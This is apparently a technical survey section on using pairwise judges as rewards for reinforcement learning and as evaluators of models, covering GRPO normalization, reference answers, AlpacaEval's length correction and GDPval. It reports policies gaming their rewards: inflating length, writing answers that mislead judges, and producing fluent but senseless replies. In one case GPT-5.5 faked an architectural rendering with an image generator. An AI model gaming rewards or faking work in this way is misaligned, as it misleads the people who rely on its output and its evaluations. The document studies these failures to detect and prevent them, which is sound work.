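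*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares how much dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify differences in win-or-lose and fractional rewards. In a group of eight with at least one win and one loss, the standard deviation of win-or-lose rewards is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division magnifies differences two to three times. It can magnify differences in fractional rewards far more. If seven rollouts each win 39 of 40 judgements and the eighth wins all 40, that one extra verdict gives the eighth an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would get with win-or-lose rewards if it alone had beaten the reference. In one of the paper's experiments, on a model that recommends items, training with fractional rewards went badly wrong after about 850 steps. Another model trained well with the same kind of reward and a control on length, so the failure is a worst case rather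 than the normal result.

In experiments with a Bradley–Terry reward, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that omitting the division by the group's standard deviation made answers better and more varied. Omitting it made little difference where rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a similar problem in image generation, where nearly equal scores for similar images turn into large advantages, which it calls "illusory". It replaces the scores with pairwise comparisons. Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which gives a group with nearly equal rewards less influence than a varied one.

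### One probability or several wins

Training can also reward a policy for beating several references. *RRC* tested this using judges and scalar reward models trained on the same 40,500 human preferences. With the probability reward, the judge compared each rollout with the current policy's most likely answer to the same question, and the reward was the probability of a verdict in the rollout's favor. With the multiple-reference reward, a fixed model wrote several reference answers to each question, and the reward was the number that the rollout beat.

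The table shows results for a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with GRPO and reward models of the same size. This version of the policy reasoned before answering.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Probability, judge reasons first | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Probability, no reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 |
| Number of references beaten | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
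| Same, majority of eight verdicts per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

The probability reward did only slightly better than the scalar score. In a separate test with smaller models, the judge had been clearly better than the scalar model at choosing between answers, so most of that advantage was lost in training. *RRC* attributes this partly to the fact that when judges reason first, their probabilities carry little information about how much better an answer is.

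Counting wins helped much more than using a single probability, but the two methods differed in other ways too. Counting wins used references from a fixed model instead of the changing policy, and based each reward on several comparisons instead of one. For a group of eight rollouts, it takes 64 judgements with eight references, or 512 with eight verdicts per comparison, while the single probability takes eight. Results improved with more references and then leveled off, declining slightly in some cases at 256. A fairer comparison would average the probabilities over the same references, which might do about as well as counting wins.

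### High scores and poor answers at ByteDance

Shen and colleagues found that answers can get worse while their win probability rises. They trained models with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters using PPO, so GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation did not cause this result. The references were ground-truth answers for reasoning tasks and the best of N answers from the starting model for other tasks. For some tasks, programs, such as those that run unit tests, graded the answers instead of a judge.

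The team added five million training questions to its original million, but they didn't help. The smaller model scored 37.7 on the team's test with or without the additional questions, and in the run that included them, the score peaked at about step 3,500 and then declined.

On about 90% of the new questions, the judge gave the policy's answer a win probability above 0.5, which should mean that the answer was better than the reference. This share was suspiciously high, because if the reference is the best of five answers, another answer from the same model should beat it only one time in six. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and exploited the judge. The exploitation was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

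To address this, they adjusted the scores for differences between subjects, kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new questions, and added these to the original million. A low win probability leaves the policy room to improve and suggests that it isn't yet exploiting the judge on that question. It can also mean that the reference answer is wrong, which selecting by score alone wouldn't detect.

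The team also changed the order of training, starting with programming questions, gradually adding mathematics and only then using the full mixture. They chose this order because the rewards for programming and mathematics are harder to exploit. The table compares the result with training on the original questions alone.

| Model and test | Original questions | Selected questions and new order |
|---|---|---|
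| 25 billion, first test | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| 25 billion, harder test | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| 150 billion, first test | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| 150 billion, harder test | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| 150 billion, graded by people | 64.4 | 67.6 |

The gains are small but consistent. The harder test gives the fairer comparison, because the researchers used the first test to choose each run's best checkpoint. On the harder test, selecting questions accounted for 1.1 points of the larger model's 1.4-point gain. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new questions instead of 10% made the smaller model worse.

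The overall improvement in the human evaluation was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but among the five kinds of task, only science and mathematics improved significantly. Creative writing, the kind of task that most needs a judge, rose from 52.1 to 54.6, but the evidence for that improvement is weaker (p = 0.09).

Shen and colleagues, who published the study at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, also compared how long each type of reward remained useful.

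| Reward | Test scores kept improving until |
|---|---|
| Verification by a program | The end of training |
| Judge with a ground-truth answer | About step 2,800 |
| Judge with the best of N answers, or Bradley–Terry reward model | About step 2,100 |

They rank the rewards in this order by resistance to hacking. The order is plausible, but each reward graded different tasks, and creative writing may be easier to fake than mathematics. The judge with best-of-N references resisted hacking no longer than the Bradley–Terry model. That model had chosen the references, so the judge was comparing rollouts with answers that already reflected the model's preferences.

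Another analysis helps explain why ground-truth answers remain useful for longer. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and measured how much the wording differed. When the answers were similar, the judge without a ground-truth answer gave them almost the same score, but the judge with one still scored them differently. A judge with a correct solution can check an answer against it line by line. Without one, its scores mainly reflect large differences, so changing style raises the policy's reward more than correcting details does.

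### An accurate judge that failed in training

In Echo-N1, Zhang and colleagues compared a scalar reward model with judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two replies. They trained the scalar model, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, on the same preferences as their empathy judges. The table gives accuracy on pairs like those in training and on pairs of replies from another model, Kimi K2.

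| Judge | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM, scalar | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Empathy judge, 32 billion | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Empathy judge, 8 billion | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 92.0% |

WorldPM was more accurate than the team's own judges, but its test was easier. The other judges had to choose correctly with the replies shown in both orders, while WorldPM, a scalar model, scores each reply separately, so order cannot affect its choice. Gemini did best on unfamiliar pairs, but it needed prompts of several thousand tokens, which made it too expensive for training.

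Reinforcement learning with WorldPM as the reward model failed quickly, with the policy's replies growing to the maximum length within a few steps, regardless of content. The preferred replies in WorldPM's training data tended to be longer, and it had apparently learned to reward length itself. With the generative empathy judge, the reward rose steadily and replies didn't reach the maximum length. But that run also rewarded replies for sounding human, which may have helped keep them short.

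The team then changed the reward from WorldPM's raw score to its estimate of the probability that the reply was better than a fixed reference reply. Reward hacking began after about 4,000 samples, compared with about 3,000 without a reference. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good reference confines the policy to more useful replies. A simpler explanation is that the sigmoid flattened the highest scores. If WorldPM scored the two replies separately, a single reference couldn't have changed the order of the rollouts for a question, only the distances between their rewards.

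Rounding the probability to a win-or-lose reward delayed the reward hacking further. This supports rounding when the reward comes from an exploitable scalar model, but the team doesn't report the same comparison for its generative judge.

The figures of 3,000 and 4,000 are readings from training curves and might differ in other runs. In both cases the policy eventually exploited the model, so the reference only delayed the failure by about a third. The paper also describes its references inconsistently. One section describes them as replies rated 3 out of 5, while another calls them high-quality and, for the WorldPM experiment, takes them from the highest-rated replies. A policy can soon beat a middling reply most of the time but has much more to learn before it can do the same against an excellent one, so it is unclear what these win probabilities mean.

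Echo-N1 also shows that a judge's test accuracy can be misleading. The team trained two judges to tell human replies from machine-written ones. On a set of difficult examples, the judge that saw only the reply was 90.6% accurate, while the judge that also saw the conversation was 31.3% accurate. But the policy trained with the reply-only judge learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context, and only the judge that saw the conversation was usable.

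After training, the model beat Qwen3-32B, the model it started from, in 79.9% of comparisons on emotional conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main evaluator and had also written the reference answers used in training, so some of that win rate may reflect Gemini's preferences.

### Training with judges that reason

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason before answering are better for training policies. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for human preferences. It labeled the data for training smaller judges and later evaluated the policies trained with those judges. Most of the experiments used absolute scores, but one part used pairwise comparison.

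The pairwise judges were versions of Qwen3 8B. After training, the judge that reasoned before answering agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs, and the judge that answered immediately agreed on 90.0%. For each question, the Llama 3.1 8B policy wrote eight rollouts, and a rollout's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat.

This reward doesn't use a reference answer. It averages 0.5 in every group, regardless of how good the rollouts are, so the researchers periodically compared the policy's answers with fixed ones from GPT-4o to see whether the policy was improving.

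Training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with absolute scores. The judge has to compare every pair of rollouts, and the number of pairs grows more than fourfold when the number of rollouts doubles. A complete run with absolute scores took about 120 hours, so the same run with a pairwise judge would take about a month. Comparing each rollout with a single reference would avoid most of the extra time.

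Training with the judge that answered immediately raised the policy's reward but lowered the scores gpt-oss-120b gave its answers. The policy trained with the reasoning judge got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. In Arena-Hard, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to much stronger models. But policies trained with reasoning judges had learned to write answers that misled judges, including some not used in their training, so these scores don't show that the answers were good.

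A second judge is therefore not a reliable safeguard, even if it is much larger than the training judge and comes from another developer. The experiments with absolute scores also tested two other common precautions. Larger judges that answered immediately delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

### Warning signs and responses

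| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The win probability rises, but people don't prefer the new answers | The policy is exploiting the judge | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain the judge on recent answers |
| Most rollouts beat a reference that should be hard to beat | The judge overrates some feature | Read the highest-scoring answers and train on lower-scoring questions |
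| Answers approach the maximum length | The judge favors length | Penalize length and balance the lengths in the judge's training pairs |
| A phrase or habit spreads across unrelated questions | The habit earns extra reward | Add a separate penalty for it |
| Rewards within a group are almost equal | The reference is too easy or the rollouts are too similar | Use a harder reference, or stop dividing by the group's standard deviation |
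| Answers to the same question become more alike | Training has narrowed the policy's choices | Start with tasks that have reliable checks and reduce the share of easily won open-ended questions |

Human labels are the best protection against an exploited judge, provided that people label the current policy's answers. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the team regularly collects new ratings and preferences for this purpose. Its judge compares a rollout with a reference on a five-level scale, and the training program converts the result to a reward between 0 and 1. With the first version of the method, quality rose and then collapsed. The team then switched to stronger judges and new references, and later corrected several forms of reward hacking, after which quality improved steadily. Because the judges and references changed together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

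Other training tasks, in which the model helped a simulated user, had taught it to ask for missing information, and it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The team added two graders to look for unnecessary content and for answers that withhold what the user asked for. The training program multiplies the preference reward by a penalty factor from each grader. If a rollout has a reward of 0.8 and one grader applies a factor of 0.5, the reward drops to 0.4. The team set the strength of each penalty according to how often the grader's flags agreed with human labels, so an unreliable grader has less influence.

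Developers can sometimes predict which habits will spread before training begins. If a habit occurs in a share π of the rollouts, and its reward lies g standard deviations above that of the alternatives, the Beam team estimates the growth of its log-odds L as

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

For the same g, a habit present in half of all rollouts grows about 13 times as fast as one present in 2%. A habit that the judge favors can therefore seem harmless for a long time and then spread quickly. The team measures π and g from a few dozen groups of scored rollouts at the start and estimates the constant κη from one earlier run. In 318 runs, predictions from the team's related formula for the average reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction. Neither formula can predict a trick that the starting model never tries.

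When a stronger judge or a person can check only some of the rollouts, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that developers using GRPO can't compensate by raising the penalty, for example by checking one rollout in ten and making the penalty ten times as large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which limits the penalty's effect. In a group of eight, even an enormous penalty lowers the caught rollout's advantage only to about −2.5, while the other seven get about +0.35 each, including any that used the same trick and weren't checked. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by seven instead of eight.) The paper instead proposes checking every rollout in a few groups, computing the advantages as usual, and only then scaling up the resulting changes to make up for the unchecked groups.

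## Using the probability to evaluate models

To evaluate a model, a developer has it answer a fixed set of questions, has a judge compare each answer with a reference, and combines the win probabilities into one score. The references usually come from another model, the *baseline*, or from human experts.

### Mean probability and share of questions won

The developer can average the win probabilities or calculate the win share, which is the percentage of questions on which the probability is above 0.5. The two methods can give opposite results. If a model gets 0.55 on four questions and 0.05 on a fifth, its win share is 80%, but its mean probability is 0.45, so on average it does worse than the reference.

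If the judge is well calibrated, the mean probability better estimates how often people would prefer the model, because the win share counts every narrow lead as a certain win. The win share is safer when the judge picks winners well but gives poorly calibrated probabilities, as many of the small judges tested by Qian and colleagues did.

For a judge that reasons before its verdict, the two scores are nearly equal. If its probabilities were 0.99 on the first four questions and 0.01 on the fifth, the mean would be 0.79.

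Both scores can also hide a weakness. A mean of 0.6 may come from 0.6 on every question, or from 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the rest, so the developer should also look at the scores for each kind of question.

### Intervals from resampled questions

A different set of similar questions would give a somewhat different score, and the *bootstrap* estimates how much the score would vary. A program draws questions at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample has as many questions as the test. It calculates the score for that sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. For the five questions above, the range is 0.25 to 0.55 for the mean and 40% to 100% for the win share, so five questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

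With 805 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a win rate of 50% is about 3.5 points either way. The interval for the mean probability is usually narrower, because probabilities vary less than wins and losses. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval is about 2.1 points either way.

When a test has several comparisons per question, the program should draw whole questions, each with all its comparisons. For example, 220 questions with nine comparisons each give 1,980 comparisons. At a win rate of 50%, treating these as independent gives an interval of ±2.2 points, but the correct interval is ±6.6 points if the nine comparisons on each question always agree. To compare two models on the same test, the program should draw the same questions for both and record the difference in their scores. Much of the variation then cancels if both models do badly on the same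 questions.

Resampling questions does not detect a systematic error by the judge. Suppose a judge's preference for long answers adds 5 points to a model's win rate. A hundred times as many questions would shrink the confidence interval from 3.5 points to 0.35, but the 5-point error would remain, and the interval would almost certainly exclude the true value.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related problem by simulating judges of unequal reliability. The 95% intervals from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew. A model with a separate reliability for each judge, much like that of Qian and colleagues, produced intervals that contained the true scores close to 95% of the time. The simulated data came from that same model,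 so it was bound to do well. The model also can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

### AlpacaEval 2.0 and the length correction

AlpacaEval 2.0 was for some time the best-known evaluation of this kind. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The score is the mean of these probabilities, so the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself.

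The judge favoured long answers so strongly that a sentence in the evaluated model's prompt could change the result. Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, then compared those answers with its standard ones.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
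| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give much detail | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The last column shows their correction, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits the judge's probabilities with the formula

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\!\frac{d}{\operatorname{sd}(d)}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right),$$

where m is the tested model, b the baseline and d the difference in length between their answers. The θ terms represent the models' general strength, φ the effect of length, and the last term the difficulty of instruction x. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. After fitting the formula, the program sets the length term to 0 and averages the resulting probabilities.

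For example, suppose the other terms add up to −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is 0.61, so the predicted probability is 0.55. Removing the length term lowers the probability to 0.40, which changes the prediction from a narrow win to a loss.

The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was not quite significant at the usual level (p = 0.07). In Chatbot Arena, people chat with two anonymous models and choose the better one.

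Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting a model's poor answers to a few characters and leaving its good ones whole, so that the formula attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% without the correction. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. Ordinary instructions about length also affected the corrected win rate, which ranged from 23% to 29% for one model in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024).

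Researchers still use AlpacaEval 2.0 to test small models after training, as in several of the experiments above. For the strongest models, newer evaluations use longer professional tasks and often rate each model against many other models instead of one baseline.

### When another baseline changes the ranking

A judge's preferences can make a ranking depend on the baseline, as with answers A and B earlier. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICML 2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They had 20 models answer the AlpacaEval instructions and GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair of models in both orders. They then used each model in turn as the baseline.

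Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4 Turbo when the baseline was Llama 3 70B (win rates of 0.68 and 0.67), but below it when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus (0.68 and 0.72). The difference between 0.68 and 0.67 is well within the margin of error for 805 questions, so chance probably explains some of the changes in rank.

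The researchers found no preference cycles among whole models. On single instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent in about 4% of cases for one group of three models with large gaps in ability, and in 8.5% for a closely matched group. GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent in more than 20% of cases for every group. Position bias contributed to the inconsistency, but some of GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistent preferences stayed the same when the order of the answers changed.

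Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every model's answers with every other model's and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into ratings. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and the reported correlations imply that the following numbers of pairs were ordered differently than in the Arena ranking:

| | Fixed baseline | Round robin |
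|---|---|---|
| Without length correction | 35 | 30 |
| With length correction | 17 | 13 |

The round robin helped, but correcting for length helped far more. A round robin also requires more comparisons, since a model added to a leaderboard of 20 must be compared with all 20 instead of one baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues therefore propose a tournament that, like a binary search, chooses each new opponent according to the model's current rating. It needs about log₂ M opponents for a leaderboard of M models, or four to five for 20, and gave almost the same correlations as the round robin. The results of either tournament still depend on which models take part.

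### Do preferences follow accuracy?

A judge that agrees with Chatbot Arena matches the preferences of the Arena's users, who may favour style over substance. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) instead used questions with known answers. On each of five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, factual recall and general reasoning, it ranked between 10 and 27 models by accuracy and compared that ranking with one from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a judge's pairwise preferences.

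The two rankings were similar. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in a different order. Correcting for style and for judges' preference for their own answers changed little.

The judges' preferences produced a ranking of models that correlated with accuracy at about 0.8, even though about 60% of comparisons were uninformative because both answers were right or both were wrong. In those comparisons, the judges relied on superficial features such as repeated text, which lowered an answer's chance of winning from 0.81 to 0.29. Repetition had no such effect when only one answer was correct. Preferences from the uninformative comparisons alone still produced a ranking that correlated with accuracy at 0.68. More accurate models probably also write more clearly, so a preference for good writing partly tracks accuracy.

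Comparing answers helped most when the judge was weak. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, a weak judge ranked 38% of model pairs differently from the accuracy ranking when it assessed each answer separately, but only 20% when it compared answers. A strong judge did about equally well with either method.

These results support using preferences to rank models, but not to estimate how good each one is. They also come from questions with definite answers, where a model's greater accuracy can show in its answers. A judge could be much less reliable at ranking responses to tasks without definite answers, such as writing condolence letters.

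### Comparison with professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation from OpenAI, uses people's work as the reference. Its 1,320 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. Tasks take an expert about seven hours on average and often require a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. On the 220 public tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by models and people, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

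The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Counting ties as full wins gives a higher score than counting them as half. A model that wins 30%, ties 40% and loses 30% is level with the experts, but its wins and ties add up to 70%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives much higher GDPval figures: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 82.3%, although it did better than GPT-5.5 on hard mathematics. A difference of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

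Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader on GPT-5. To measure agreement, they scored each verdict 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost, then subtracted the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts. Tossing a coin would give about 50%, so the 5-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' advantage over chance. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from an expert's, and the grader agreed less with people on the work of capable OpenAI models. The researchers excluded 12 tasks because of the grader's limitations, such as having no internet access and being able to run only Python, and they still recommend human graders.

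The Remote Labor Index suggests that the problem can be much worse. It has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design, and human evaluators decide whether a model's work is at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 16.1% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Automated judges ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a rendering, and a judge could detect this only by opening the flawed 3D model.

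GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, although both benchmarks compare its work with a professional's. A win rate against experts therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks were used.

Most recent figures for GDPval tasks come from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version with automated judges. The judges compare models with one another, and the company publishes the results as Elo ratings, a Bradley–Terry scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. The first version used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 the company replaced it with a rotating panel of three judges and rescaled the ratings so that experts' work scored about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.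 Version 2.1 still uses a panel but sets the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1,600, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains.

On 26 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, plus or minus 26. Its predicted chance of beating DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 82%. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was second with 1,857 points. A nine-point lead means a win probability of only 51%, so the order of these two is uncertain.

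According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis released a harder test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. The firm argued that GDPval makes work too easy by putting every necessary detail in the prompt. In GDPx, models sometimes have to search thousands of files for the facts, and the best model completed only 12% of the test.

### Correcting a cheap judge with human labels

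Human graders are too expensive for every comparison, but a small set of their verdicts can correct a cheap judge. Suppose the judge compares a model with a baseline on 1,000 questions and prefers the model on 700. People then label a random 200 of the questions. They prefer the model in 80% of the cases where the judge did, and in 25% of the cases where the judge preferred the baseline. The corrected win rate is

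$$0.7\times0.80+0.3\times0.25=0.635,$$

instead of 0.70.

In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) generalizes this to judges that give a margin z instead of only a verdict. He uses the labeled questions to fit a curve that converts each margin into a probability, then averages these probabilities over all the questions. His simplest curve, σ(βz), can correct a judge that is too confident but not one that favours the baseline's style, because the curve always gives 0.5 when the margin is 0. Correcting that bias requires an added constant, as in Platt scaling, or separate rates for wins and losses, as in the example.

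The interval has to allow for errors in the correction, because the labels are also a sample. In the example, treating the correction as exact gives an interval of about 1.6 points either way, while including its uncertainty gives 5.9 points. The 200 labels alone would give 6.7 points. The judge's 1,000 verdicts narrow the interval only as much as about 56 extra human labels would, because this judge is wrong more than a fifth of the time. A bootstrap includes the correction's uncertainty if it also redraws the labeled questions and refits the correction each time.

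Sood's data give limited support for his method. He used a public sample in which GPT-4.1 nano had scored 480 answers, and 61% of its scores were exactly 0.85. On 49 pairs of answers to the same question, the judge tied 23 and chose correctly in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 26 pairs involved a deliberately unhelpful model. The judge got all 18 right, but only four of the remaining eight. The "correct" labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the analysis doesn't show how well the correction recovers human preferences.

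Labels for one model's answers may not correct the judge's errors on another's. In the Remote Labor Index, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a larger factor than they did Opus 4.8, so a single correction for both would leave an error in each score. The developer should label some answers from every model in the comparison and repeat this when adding a new model.

### When a win rate misleads

A weak or dated baseline makes strong models hard to tell apart. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the difference between win rates of 96% and 98% is as large as the difference between 50% and 67%. With 805 questions, the first difference barely exceeds the margin of error, while the second far exceeds it. A high win rate may also reflect a weak baseline more than a strong model. AlpacaEval's baseline dates from November 2023, so beating it is no longer much of an achievement. A developer who replaces the baseline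 should test some of the older models against the new baseline.

A judge may favour a model it is related to. Dubois and colleagues tested this with three judges. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 45.5% with Mistral Large as the judge. The other three models also gained between 4 and 10 points with Mistral Large as the judge, so self-preference explains only part of the 12.8-point gain. The order of the models was the same with all three judges. Using an unrelated judge therefore matters most when the models have similar win rates or when the win rate itself is of interest.

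Questions on which both answers are wrong can also distort a win rate. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the model and the baseline are both right on 40, both wrong on 40, only the model is right on 15, and only the baseline is right on five. Their accuracies are then 55% and 45%. If the judge always picks the correct answer when there is only one, and picks the model's answer for its style on 70% of the other questions, the model's win rate is 71%. If the judge favors the model's style on only 30% of those questions, the win rate is 39%, even though the model is more accurate.

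Developers can avoid this by checking correctness separately. AA-Briefcase, an evaluation of office work by Artificial Analysis, uses pass-or-fail checks to determine whether a model followed instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Judges compare its work with another model's only on analytical quality and presentation. In Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a judge checks each answer to a finance or law question against 10 to 30 criteria written by experts, without comparing it with another answer. The judge agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (79.6%). GDPval's grader didn't come as close to matching the agreement between experts, perhaps because judging whether an answer meets one criterion is easier than deciding which of two pieces of work is better overall.
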